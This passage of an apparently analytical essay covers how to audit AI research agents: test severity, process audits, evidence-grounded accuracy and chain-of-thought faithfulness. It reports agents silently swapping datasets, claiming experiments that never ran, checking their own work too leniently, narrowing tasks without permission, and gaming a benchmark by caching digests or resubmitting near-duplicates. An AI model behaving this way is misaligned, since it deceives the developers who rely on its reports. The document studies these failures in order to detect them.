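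Rubin's last argument is that researchers often depart from their plans for good reasons. For example, they might switch to a different statistical test when the data violate the assumptions of the planned one. He cites reviews from five fields in which, on average, about three-quarters of preregistered studies deviated from their plans. If a procedure allows such changes, hypothetical repeats of the study would lead to an unknown number of different tests, so nobody can calculate the procedure's error rate. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, had already argued that a deviation can raise severity as well as lower it, and can make an inference more valid. As Rubin describes Lakens's position, other researchers can judge a deviation by considering which analyses would have been defensible and what results they would have given. Rubin thinks Lakens underestimates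 the problem, because each new sample might call for a different change.

Developers can actually run the repeats with an agent, whereas with human researchers they have to stay imaginary. They could give the agent 200 tasks in which no method works, let it change its plans as it normally would, and count how often it reports a success. If it does so 30 times, its false-positive rate on such tasks is about 15%, and nobody has to list every choice it might have made. The tasks would need to resemble real ones closely enough that the agent doesn't notice the difference, and the rate might not carry over to other kinds of research. Even so, developers could measure a rate that Rubin reasonably says is unknown for human researchers.

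### What an agent has to record

To assess severity, a reader needs a record of every test the agent tried, including failures, abandoned runs, repeated submissions and changes of random seed. The record should also show when the agent looked at its results and why it stopped. A Bayesian who ignores stopping rules still needs the complete results, since an agent that leaves out an unfavourable batch has changed the data.

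One agent's trajectory may not be enough to judge how severe a test was. Suppose five agents share a leaderboard, each tries 30 independent methods, and they report the best one overall. Someone who reads only the winner's trajectory will count 30 attempts and calculate a severity of 0.50 for a 4-point cut, but the severity is 0.03 when all 150 attempts are counted.

Before each important test, the agent should also write down what result would count against its claim. Chen and colleagues require agents to describe a method before seeing its score, but the description needn't say what score would count as failure. An agent could therefore call a 4-point cut a success and a 1-point cut a promising start, so no likely result would lead it to give up the method.

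In the favouritism run, by contrast, the agent checked whether users from other labs received equal praise, which would have counted against the claim.

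## What do process audits find that answer scores miss?

Because agents' final reports often leave out what else they tried, several research groups have compared agents' conclusions with their logs, code and written reasoning. They found problems that an answer score can miss: datasets that agents had replaced without saying so, claims about experiments that never ran, and results that agents collected and then ignored.

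### What a finished paper leaves out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can carry out a research task and write a paper on it. The systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts some strings of coloured shapes and rejects others. The researchers invented this task so that the systems could not have seen it in training.

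In one experiment with Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. If 30% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect rule should score only about 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test answers. Neither system did this. But in one run Agent Laboratory reported 71%, which would have given a reader little reason to suspect a problem, while its code showed that it had used only part of the data. In another run it made up its own dataset, according to its logs, to work faster. The finished papers mentioned neither change. The AI Scientist v2 also cut down or replaced the data in five runs.

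Luo and colleagues also examined how the systems choose which experiment to report. They took five completed experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Both systems favoured experiments with strong test scores, even when the other results were weak. This is the same problem as trying 20 methods and reporting the best, but it is built into the software and happens on every project.

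They also had a language model judge whether such flaws were present. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about as often as a coin toss, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

If 30 out of 100 papers were flawed and the auditor were equally accurate on flawed and sound ones, it would pass about 50 with the papers alone. Of those, 15 would be flawed, so a pass would be almost no evidence that a paper was sound. With logs and code, it would pass about 60, of which eight would be flawed. It would also wrongly flag 18 sound papers, so someone would still have to check each flagged paper. These figures are for an AI auditor, not human reviewers, and they cover only the kinds of flaw that the researchers chose to study. An auditor may do worse on flaws that nobody has thought to look for.

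### Papers that contradict their own records

More recent agents have similar problems on real research questions. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, who proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents each attempted every follow-up, producing 135 papers. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a full list of the conditions their work had to meet.

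Nobody had done these follow-ups before, so there was no reference answer. Instead, an AI judge checked each paper, along with its code and logs, against the conditions. Some conditions concerned integrity, such as requiring that every number in the paper be traceable to a log entry. Others concerned whether the submission was complete and met the scientist's standard for success.

No submission met all the conditions, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity. In 90 cases the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not done. (Many papers had more than one of these faults.)

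A single failed condition was enough to fail a paper, so some of the 114 may have had only a minor fault. Lee and colleagues also counted how many papers met at least 90% of the integrity conditions:

| Agent | Papers meeting every integrity condition | Papers meeting at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
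| Each of the other six | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Even by the easier standard, 104 papers fail. The six agents at the bottom met only 54% to 67% of the integrity conditions on average, so strict grading isn't the main reason for their results. Models differ widely, so we can infer little about one agent from an audit of another.

One reason to be cautious about the ranking is that GPT-6 Astra, which came first, was also the judge. It graded every submission four times, but a model may repeatedly overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make. Astra's lead would be more convincing if a different judge had confirmed it.

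The agents were especially bad at keeping the records that an auditor needs. In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files were missing or inadequate, even though the instructions had asked for them. These files included plans written before the tests ran, training logs for each random seed, and lists of what the agent had attempted.

Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the trajectories themselves to find out what went wrong. In 58, the agent was too lenient when checking its own work. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of trying again. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission.

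In one case of lenient checking, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to test four groups of methods at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, but copied the list of experiments from the first. The checker therefore reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent continued to rely on this result in later reviews. A reader of the paper could not have noticed the missing runs, but comparing the checker with the original plan reveals them immediately.

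Some of the behaviour that Lee and colleagues criticise is more defensible. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve the method, it acknowledged that it had missed its targets and based the paper on those results. Lee and colleagues count this as giving up too early, because the agent had a specific objective and no time limit. But a developer would much rather receive an honest report of a failed method than a false report of success, and an audit should distinguish between them.

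The counts don't show that any of these behaviours caused the failures. None of the 135 submissions succeeded, so there were no successful trajectories to compare them with, and lenient checking might be just as common in good research by agents.

### Evidence that agents collect and ignore

An agent can also describe its work accurately and still reason badly. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., April 2026) reported on more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, had a well-defined procedure. Others, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution, required agents to form and test hypotheses.

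To study the reasoning, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps of each trajectory as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer. The model then added links between the steps, such as from a test to the evidence it produced, or from one hypothesis to another that replaced it. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. A hypothesis with no link to a test, for example, is an untested claim. They coded 626 trajectories in this way, so the percentages below describe a sample and not all 25,000 runs:

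| Pattern | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|
| The agent collected evidence and didn't use it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| The agent never revised a hypothesis | 71% |
| The agent revised a hypothesis after evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests supported one hypothesis | 7% |

In one run, an agent had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It retrieved a list of 20 candidates that included the right answer, then ignored the list and guessed structures one by one. In another, the agent simulated the spectrum of its favoured molecule and noticed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real sample had three. It wrote that this ruled out the molecule, then submitted that molecule anyway.

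The 68% figure is the share of trajectories in which the pattern appears, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of overlooking any given result. It would have a 64% chance of overlooking at least one in a run with 20 results, but only a 23% chance in a run with five. A fairly careful agent that runs many tests could therefore look worse by this measure than a careless one that runs few.

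The checks on the coding are also weaker than they look. Three experts reviewed the labels and links in 25 trajectories, and they agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. But Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.067. Both figures can be right because the experts approved nearly everything. Two reviewers who each approved 96% of the labels at random would agree about 92% of the time.

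Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted version of kappa, which comes to 0.853. For a yes-or-no judgement, this version is twice the agreement rate minus one, so it adds no information beyond that rate. The review shows that experts seldom objected to the model's labels, but it is poor evidence that they would have spotted the same mistakes or drawn similar diagrams from scratch.

The models were also old by the standards of late 2026: GPT-4o from 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025 and an open model, GPT-OSS-120B. The percentages may be quite different for current agents, though the leniency that Lee and colleagues found in newer ones suggests the underlying problem remains.

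Agents ignored evidence most often on routine tasks. The rate was 82% on tasks with a well-defined procedure and 60% on those that required hypotheses. Yet agents solved some of the routine tasks almost every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on one that involved placing molecules on crystal surfaces. The coding rules may explain part of this, because they count every response from a tool as evidence. If a tool confirms that it has saved a file and the agent moves on, the confirmation may be counted as ignored evidence, even though it required no action.

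A routine task doesn't usually call for rival hypotheses either. Ríos-García and colleagues accept that the agents' usual way of working is adequate for following a procedure, but object that agents work the same way when a problem demands more. Skipping a step is a fault if the result could have changed what the agent should do next, and this can happen in routine work too. Claude Fable 5 needed only to compare two lists to find its four missing runs, which required no scientific insight.

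### Similar scores from different investigations

Process measures can also help explain an agent's score. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models three times on each of 36 tasks, such as training a better model or speeding up a program. An automatic verifier scored successive versions of the work from 0 to 1, so the team could follow an agent's progress during a run.

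They divided this progress into three measures. Solution framing reflects how high the score gets and how early. Execution reflects how often a new version runs correctly, with deductions for errors along the way. Feedback control reflects how much of its best score an agent keeps and how well it recovers when a change makes things worse. Two of the models had very similar results but reached them differently:

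| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.663 | 0.652 |
| Solution framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Average number of versions scored | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| Share of its best score reached by the first version | 45% | 84% |
| Credit for recovering from setbacks | 0.61 | 0.32 |

Gemini usually started with a good solution and changed little, while GPT-5.5 started lower and improved over many rounds. A developer might therefore improve Gemini by making it keep revising, and GPT-5.5 by helping it start with better ideas.

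The labels can mislead, though. Gemini appears to be better at using feedback, but it got much less credit than GPT-5.5 for recovering from setbacks. Its high mark for feedback control comes mainly from keeping its best score and having few setbacks, which is easier for an agent that tries only two or three versions. Li and colleagues note this and warn that a short run can earn a high mark without showing that the agent can recover.

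A more basic limitation is that solution framing and feedback control are calculated from the task score. Solution framing averages the best score so far over rounds 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 20, weighting each period equally. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 immediately and never improves, while another scores 0.2 for ten rounds and 0.6 from then on. Both finish on 0.6, but their solution framing scores are 0.6 and 0.33. The measure shows which agent started faster, but not whether either understood the problem. If the first agent got its 0.6 by tricking the verifier, the trick would raise its process score too.

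### When a rising score misleads

Li and colleagues took each model's best solution to each task, 252 in total, and had Claude Opus 4.8 classify them from the code changes, version history and experiment notes. It classified 16 as exploiting a shortcut in the evaluation. Eight of these came from GPT-5.5, more than a fifth of its 36 best solutions. Only three of the 252 solutions used a new approach.

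In a particularly clear example, Gemini had to speed up a program that computes SHA-256 digests, which are short fingerprints of data. Its version computed the digest during the warm-up period, stored it, and returned the stored copy during the timed run. Gemini's best score rose by 0.62, although the program computed digests no faster than before.

The same thing can happen in alignment runs. In one set of 2026 runs, teams of four to six Claude agents worked on alignment tasks and competed on a leaderboard. One team tried to teach a model new combinations of concepts without making it less coherent. The team's score on held-out data climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. Closer inspection showed that one agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a rival's. Another had decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical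 versions, hoping for a lucky result.

A flat score can mislead too. A second team, trying to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training, reached the maximum score almost immediately, so its agents invented harder tests and used them to develop a better method. The researchers considered this their most successful run, although the score could hardly have increased to reflect the later progress.

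Auditing the process takes time. These runs usually lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions each, and the agents' descriptions of their work became harder to understand as a run went on. The most useful shortcut was to copy an agent's conversation partway through and ask the copy what it was trying to achieve. This takes little effort, but the agent may lie, and the question may prompt it to give the answer the researcher wants. Researchers also tend to look for what they expect. One had dismissed a whole run before these questions revealed some serious work in it.

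Checking against a fixed list is much easier to automate. The agents in Lee and colleagues' study spent 1,943 hours producing their papers, and the judge graded them in 63 hours, or about 28 minutes per paper compared with more than 14 hours to produce one. Most of the human effort came beforehand, when scientists specified what each paper had to establish and made 112 edits to the draft instructions and conditions. A developer who audits hundreds of runs of the same kind can reuse the same list, but a one-off investigation needs its own.

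### Does a cleaner investigation give a better finding?

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that a result isn't justified if the agent ignored contrary evidence while reaching it. They may be right, but they analysed the patterns in the trajectories separately from whether the answers were correct. They did find that reasoning ability predicts success, but measured that ability with separate test questions, not from the trajectories.

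In their comparison of models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got the best results on most tasks, revised its hypotheses after contrary evidence in 41% of trajectories, compared with 13% for GPT-OSS-120B. But it also left evidence unused in 81%, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. (These figures come from the table in the same appendix. The appendix's text gives different ones, but the table's fit the headline results better.) GPT-OSS-120B often produced malformed output, so it may have had less evidence to ignore. The comparison also covers only three models, which is far too few to show which habits lead to correct answers.

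One of their experiments comes closer to testing cause and effect. They had agents continue from partway through an earlier run. On the tasks that required hypotheses, starting with one or two steps from a successful run hardly helped, while starting from a nearly complete failed run cut success rates to 12% or less. This suggests that agents have trouble abandoning a bad line of reasoning. However, the researchers also repeated the failed run's actions, so an agent that had to identify ions might have inherited a sample that was mostly used up.

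The results from *Into the Unknown* also show that an agent can act with integrity without succeeding. GPT-6 Astra met every integrity condition on 11 papers, but none of its papers fully met the scientist's standard. An agent can report its work faithfully and still choose a poor method or test the wrong thing.

An audit is therefore more informative when it finds a serious fault than when it finds none. If an auditor finds from the logs that a decisive experiment never ran, the conclusion loses that support, even if it later turns out to be true. But an experiment that ran exactly as described may still be a poor test of the claim.

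## Can a reader tell whether the evidence drove the answer?

An audit can confirm that an agent ran an experiment, but the result may have had no effect on the agent's answer. For example, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 a file of gene activity in cells from human hamstring tendon. They asked which of four genes "was used to identify endothelial cells", the cells that line blood vessels. The official answer was PECAM1, but they had deleted that gene from the file. The agent noticed, writing that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list". It still answered PECAM1, calling it "the only option left", and got full marks.

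With the complete file, the same agent gave the same answer, and its trajectory looked like a careful analyst's work. A reader could not tell from that second trajectory that the agent would have named PECAM1 whatever the file contained.

### Why one run isn't enough

Zhang and Li call an answer evidence-grounded if it stays the same when the evidence stays the same and switches when someone reverses the evidence. If someone removes the evidence, the agent should change its answer or say that the data can't settle the question. They argue that no grader can establish grounding from a single run on the original data, even with the full trajectory and the answer key.

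Any run could have come from either of two agents that take identical steps on the original data. On a reversed version of the data, one would follow the evidence to the new answer and the other would repeat the old one. A grader who sees only the original run, which is the same for both agents, has to give them the same verdict, so the verdict is wrong for one of them.

This means a reader can't be certain whether the evidence drove the answer. But the proof shows only that two such agents could exist, not that both are common. A reader can still reasonably trust an agent more if it calculated the decisive comparison and quoted the result than if it opened the file and quoted nothing.

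One run can also sometimes show that the evidence played no part. If an agent answers without opening the file, no edit to the file could have changed that answer, leaving aside chance variation between runs. The proof doesn't cover this case. The proof also applies to reruns, because two agents could give the same answers on every version of the data tried so far and different answers on the next. Reruns give much better evidence than a single run, but they don't give certainty.

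### Three versions of the same data

Zhang and Li started with 193 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of individual cells. Only 22 could be decided by a single statistic calculated from the data. They dropped four of those because the data didn't support the official answer, which left 18. For the tendon question, the statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. Zhang and Li chose each statistic in advance and recalculated it on every edited file to confirm that the edit had worked.

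They made three edited versions of each file. For the tendon question, the first version shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed some identifiers, which left the evidence intact. The second deleted PECAM1. The third swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, so that the data pointed to PAX7. They also had to remove accidental clues, because during development one agent discovered a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file.

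Six agents made 16 runs on this question. All 16 answered PECAM1 on the original and shuffled files, but they differed on the other two:

| Runs | Answer with PECAM1 deleted | Answer with the values swapped | Evidence-grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1, but reported that the data can't decide | PAX7 | Yes |
| 2 (GPT-5.6-Terra) | PECAM1, reported partial support | PAX7 | No |
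| 11 (all the others) | PECAM1, reported partial support | PECAM1 | No |

Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of runs that pass three conditions together:

P[correct on the original data, and (answer changes or agent reports a lack of support when the evidence is gone), and new answer given when the evidence is reversed]

On this question, ordinary accuracy is 16 out of 16 and evidence-grounded accuracy is 3 out of 16. The official scoring rewarded the wrong behavior on the swapped file, giving full marks to the 11 runs that ignored the swap and no marks to the five that followed it.

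### High scores without the data

Across all 18 questions, the three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Shuffling the files changed their answers no more often than rerunning the models did, so chance variation doesn't explain the gap.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
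|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Haiku has the lowest accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead comes from cases where it changed its answer when the evidence disappeared but didn't say that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of the measure that requires the agent to say evidence is missing, every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

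The 41% probably understates how often the data mattered. If exactly one of four options is right, an agent that rules out three genes by measuring them has good grounds for choosing the fourth, even if the fourth is missing from the file. Zhang and Li count this as ungrounded unless the agent also reports that the data can't decide. About one in five correct runs fitted this pattern. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence, 61% for the Claude models, doesn't have this problem.

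These estimates also come from very few questions. For Opus, the 95% interval for following reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%. But researchers have found a similar reliance on prior knowledge in AI answers to medical questions. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 81% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that came with images, and still scored 68% when the images were missing.

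### Hiding the names of the genes

An agent might ignore reversed evidence because it can't analyse the data, or because it already has an answer in mind. To tell these explanations apart, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions and their files. The evidence was the same, but the agents could no longer recall what they knew about a familiar gene.

Without data, the Claude models' accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 27%, about what guessing would achieve. With data, it barely changed (94% and 91%). The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. So the agents could do the analysis all along, but their knowledge of the genes seems to have stopped them from using its results.

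However, agents followed the reversed evidence in 62% of runs on questions they had answered correctly without data, and in 57% of runs on the rest. If prior knowledge were the full explanation, the first figure should be lower. Zhang and Li consider the experiment with hidden names the more direct test, which is reasonable because questions that agents can answer from memory may also be easier to analyse.

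Models can also rely too little on their prior knowledge. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models that had to revise their beliefs as new results arrived overreacted to those results, losing most of their original belief after the first step.

### Should a good scientist believe the file?

A competent biologist who saw a file in which PAX7 marked endothelial cells would suspect a labelling mistake before doubting the textbooks. One agent, Claude Sonnet 5, responded this way when Zhang and Li moved the activity of RHO, a gene characteristic of the eye's rod cells, to cone cells in the data. It correctly suspected the RHO column, writing that it "looks mis-annotated", and answered "from known biology".

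*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) gives the general Bayesian rule that evidence should overturn a familiar answer when it favours the new answer more strongly than prior knowledge favours the old one. Suppose prior knowledge favours PECAM1 by 10,000 to 1, and one file in 500 has labels mixed up in just this way. The file can't favour PAX7 by more than about 500 to 1, however many cells it contains, so PECAM1 is still ahead by about 20 to 1. But if the question is which of two cell types became more common during an illness, prior knowledge might favour one answer by only 3 to 1. The same file should then easily change the agent's mind.

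The first of Zhang and Li's two replies is that a scientist who rejects a measurement should say so, but in most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict. This is a good reply, although the agents did indicate some doubt. When asked how far the data supported their answer, they claimed full support in only 13% of these runs.

Their second reply is less convincing. They say that agents followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67% of the time). Seven of the 18 questions are about cell-type proportions. The Claude models followed the reversal in every run on four of them, in no run on two, and in two-thirds of runs on the seventh. Zhang and Li acknowledge that two of the seven, including one that no run followed, allow a second reasonable analysis. Without those two, the figure is 80%.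 Five questions are too few to settle the matter, but the agents may have been distinguishing between plausible and implausible data better than the 67% suggests.

Chauhan describes a run in which an agent set its own evidence aside because it preferred a simpler law, not because it suspected the data. The agent had to find the law of motion in a simulated world where drag increased with speed to the power of 1.6. Its analysis gave a power of about 1.54, but it reported the familiar law, in which drag is proportional to speed. That law then passed both tests on unseen data. The study is small and unfinished, with only 20 graded runs in altered worlds, but it shows that testing an answer's predictions may not reveal that the agent ignored its own evidence.

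### Tracking the truth or tracking the file

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1981 that knowledge tracks the truth. As *Where Tracking Loses Traction* (Barrington, 2020) describes his account, someone knows a claim if (1) it is true, (2) they believe it, (3) they would not believe it if it were false, and (4) they would still believe it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. Reversing the evidence resembles a test of the third condition, and shuffling the file a test of the fourth.

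Most philosophers now reject the third condition as a requirement for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001). One reason is that it implies a man can know that he has hands but can't know that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon. This objection needn't concern people testing agents, who only want to know how an answer responds to realistic changes.

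A more important difference is that Nozick asked what a person would believe if the *fact* were different, while Zhang and Li changed only the file. Swapping two columns does not stop PECAM1 from marking endothelial cells in real tendons. The tendon question is also about which gene "was used", and no edit can change what the original researchers did. So an agent that kept PECAM1 was still tracking the truth, though not through the data it was given.

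Barrington's main objection to Nozick also applies to this kind of test. Suppose someone breaks a window with a rock, but a bird would have flown into the window if the rock had missed. The rock broke the window, even though the window would have broken without it. Similarly, an agent may base its answer on a measurement of PECAM1 and rely on memory only when the gene is missing. Deleting the gene then leaves the answer unchanged, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the agent never used the measurement.

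Nozick discussed a similar case, in which a grandmother sees that her grandson is well, but her family would have lied to her if he had been ill. He asked what she would believe if she still used the same method, looking at him. Hiding the gene names likewise prevents the agents from falling back on memory. It shows that they can reach the answer from the data, but not whether they did so when they could see the names.

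### Better graders and better questions

Zhang and Li also had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol grade the trajectories. The judges saw the question, the official answer and a shortened record of the run, but didn't know that anyone might have edited the data. To test the judges, Zhang and Li compared runs that followed the reversed evidence with runs that didn't, and counted how often the run that followed it got the higher grade. A judge that graded at random would score 0.5.

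| Grader | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official scoring | Match the answer key | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Standard | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Standard | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Grade the support for the answer | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Grade the support for the answer | 0.73 |

Under the standard instructions, the judges favored answers that matched the key, even when the shortened record included the agent's own statements that evidence was missing. Under the new instructions, matching the key wasn't enough, and judges were to give low marks to any answer the agent's own analysis didn't support. This reversed the result, though the judges still gave some credit to answers whose evidence was missing. However, they were grading runs on edited data, where agents that follow the evidence behave differently from agents that ignore it. On the original data the two may look the same,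 and then no instruction would help a judge tell them apart.

Changing the question also helped. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude models never chose it on intact data but chose it in 57% of runs where the evidence was missing. The credit they got for repeating the official answer in those runs fell from 77% to 31%, so much of the apparent failure came from forcing the models to pick an answer. When the evidence was reversed, the option lowered credit for the old answer only from 30% to 21%.

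An agent can also follow the evidence and still be wrong. In a synthetic genetics problem, Opus estimated a difference of 1.87 between two groups, and −1.87 after Zhang and Li swapped the groups. The right answers were 2.40 and −2.40, so it scored zero both times.

### Can the written reasoning settle it?

Reading an agent's reasoning to see what it relied on would be much less work than rerunning the agent on edited data. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this works. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT) mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

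Those models are now old, and newer results vary widely. Young (2026) ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models in *Lie to Me* and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Across the models, the reasoning acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time, but the final answer did so only about 28.6% of the time. An auditor who reads only an agent's report may therefore miss influences that appear in its reasoning.

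Models are less likely to follow a hint without saying so when using the hint requires calculation. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) compared simple hints, which gave a wrong answer outright, with hints that the model had to calculate. All 11 models followed simple hints to some extent, often without saying so. With the harder hints, the rate at which most models did this without saying so fell close to chance, probably because they couldn't do the calculation without writing it down. Remembering that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells takes no calculation, so this finding helps an auditor least with the kind of influence that Zhang and Li were looking for.

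Some researchers think such tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful, because a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step account. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that developers can't trust everything in the reasoning but may still learn enough from it to monitor a model. Both points are fair, but while an incomplete record can be useful to an auditor looking for signs of sabotage, it is a poor basis for deciding which piece of evidence produced an answer.

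Even a complete record can be hard to interpret. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) studied small models solving maths problems. They restarted the model 50 times from each step of its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one solution, two steps looked almost identical because both suggested checking for a mistake, but the first made no difference, while the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues also trained AI readers to spot the important steps. These readers did fairly well when the final answer was wrong, but achieved only 10–20% of the best possible score when it was right. The researchers could tell which steps mattered only because they had rerun the model.

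### A version for alignment

Alignment researchers have reason to run tests like these. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined methods that use one language model to describe another's internal activity in words. On a common test, the describing model could do well without access to the other model's internals, and its descriptions often reflected its own knowledge. Haklay and colleagues took a step towards checking for this by adding noise to their circuit agent's results, but the noise never changed which answer was correct.

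As an illustration, take the agent that found a model favouring Anthropic researchers. A developer could run the same agent on four versions of the task:

| Version | What the developer changes | What the agent should report |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | The model favours Anthropic researchers |
| Intact | File names and the order of the initial examples | The same |
| Withdrawn | The chat tool blocks any message that names an employer | The evidence doesn't settle whom the model favours |
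| Reversed | A model trained to favour researchers at another lab replaces the target | The model favours the other lab's researchers |

Before running the agent, the developer would send each target the same 100 messages under different employers' names and compare the praise, to confirm that the edit had worked. The agent's instructions would have to allow "the evidence doesn't settle this" as an answer. Repeating the test with invented lab names would also help, in case the agent remembers the published list of hidden behaviours.

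In the reversed version, the developer changes the model itself, so the fact changes along with the evidence. An agent that still reported favouritism towards Anthropic would be wrong, and it couldn't defend its answer by saying it distrusted the data. This makes the test fairer than swapping columns in a file, and closer to what Nozick had in mind.

Running each version three times would take 12 runs instead of one, and the developer would also have to train a second model. For some findings, no suitable second model exists. To test an agent's report that a highly capable model isn't scheming, a developer would need a similar model that is known to be scheming. The developer could swap the labels on the test results instead, but an agent that rejected the swapped results might be right to do so.

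## Does exploring alternatives predict correct findings?

Running an agent again on altered evidence is expensive, and for some findings it isn't possible. It would be easier to look in the trajectory for a process feature, meaning a measurable property of the investigation, that correlates with correct conclusions. One candidate is whether the agent considered rival explanations. Scientists have advised each other to do this for well over a century, but researchers have only recently begun to check whether agents that do it are right more often.

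### Why rivals should help

The geologist T. C. Chamberlin made the classic case in an 1890 essay on "the method of multiple working hypotheses". He thought a researcher with only one explanation grows fond of it, as a parent does of a child, and starts looking for facts that fit. Having several explanations gives the researcher less reason to favour any of them. Chamberlin also thought the first successful explanation is often incomplete. For example, he believed that rivers, glaciers and movements of the earth's crust had all helped to form the basins of the Great Lakes, so a geologist who stopped at one cause would have missed the others.

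In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt turned this idea into a procedure, which he called strong inference. The researcher lists rival hypotheses, designs an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them, runs it, and starts again with those that remain. If there are eight hypotheses and each experiment excludes half of those remaining, three experiments are enough to find the right one, while checking them one at a time could take seven. Platt believed that molecular biology and high-energy physics were moving unusually fast because researchers in those fields routinely worked this way, though his evidence was mostly examples.

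Platt's method relies on discriminating experiments, whose results differ depending on which rival hypothesis is true. To design one, a researcher has to work out what each hypothesis predicts. A list of rivals is of little use without this step, which seems to be the hardest for agents.

### What a failed search is worth

Agents often report that they looked for other explanations and found none. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) examines when such a failure supports a theory. It argues that if scientists search hard for a rival theory and don't find one, there are probably few rivals to find. And if there are few rivals, the scientists' theory is more likely to fit future observations.

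The first stage works only as far as the search would have found a rival. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that no serious rival exists, and *c* the chance that the search would catch a rival if there were one. Then:

P(no rival, given a failed search) = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

Suppose *p* is 0.5. A failed search that would catch a rival 10% of the time raises it to 0.53, which is hardly worth reporting. A search that would catch one 80% of the time raises it to 0.83. (This is the idea of severity again, applied to a search instead of a test.)

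For the second stage, suppose the theory has a 95% chance of being right if it has no serious rival and a 45% chance if it has one. Before any search, the theory is 70% likely to be right. The weak search raises this to 71% and the strong one to 87%.

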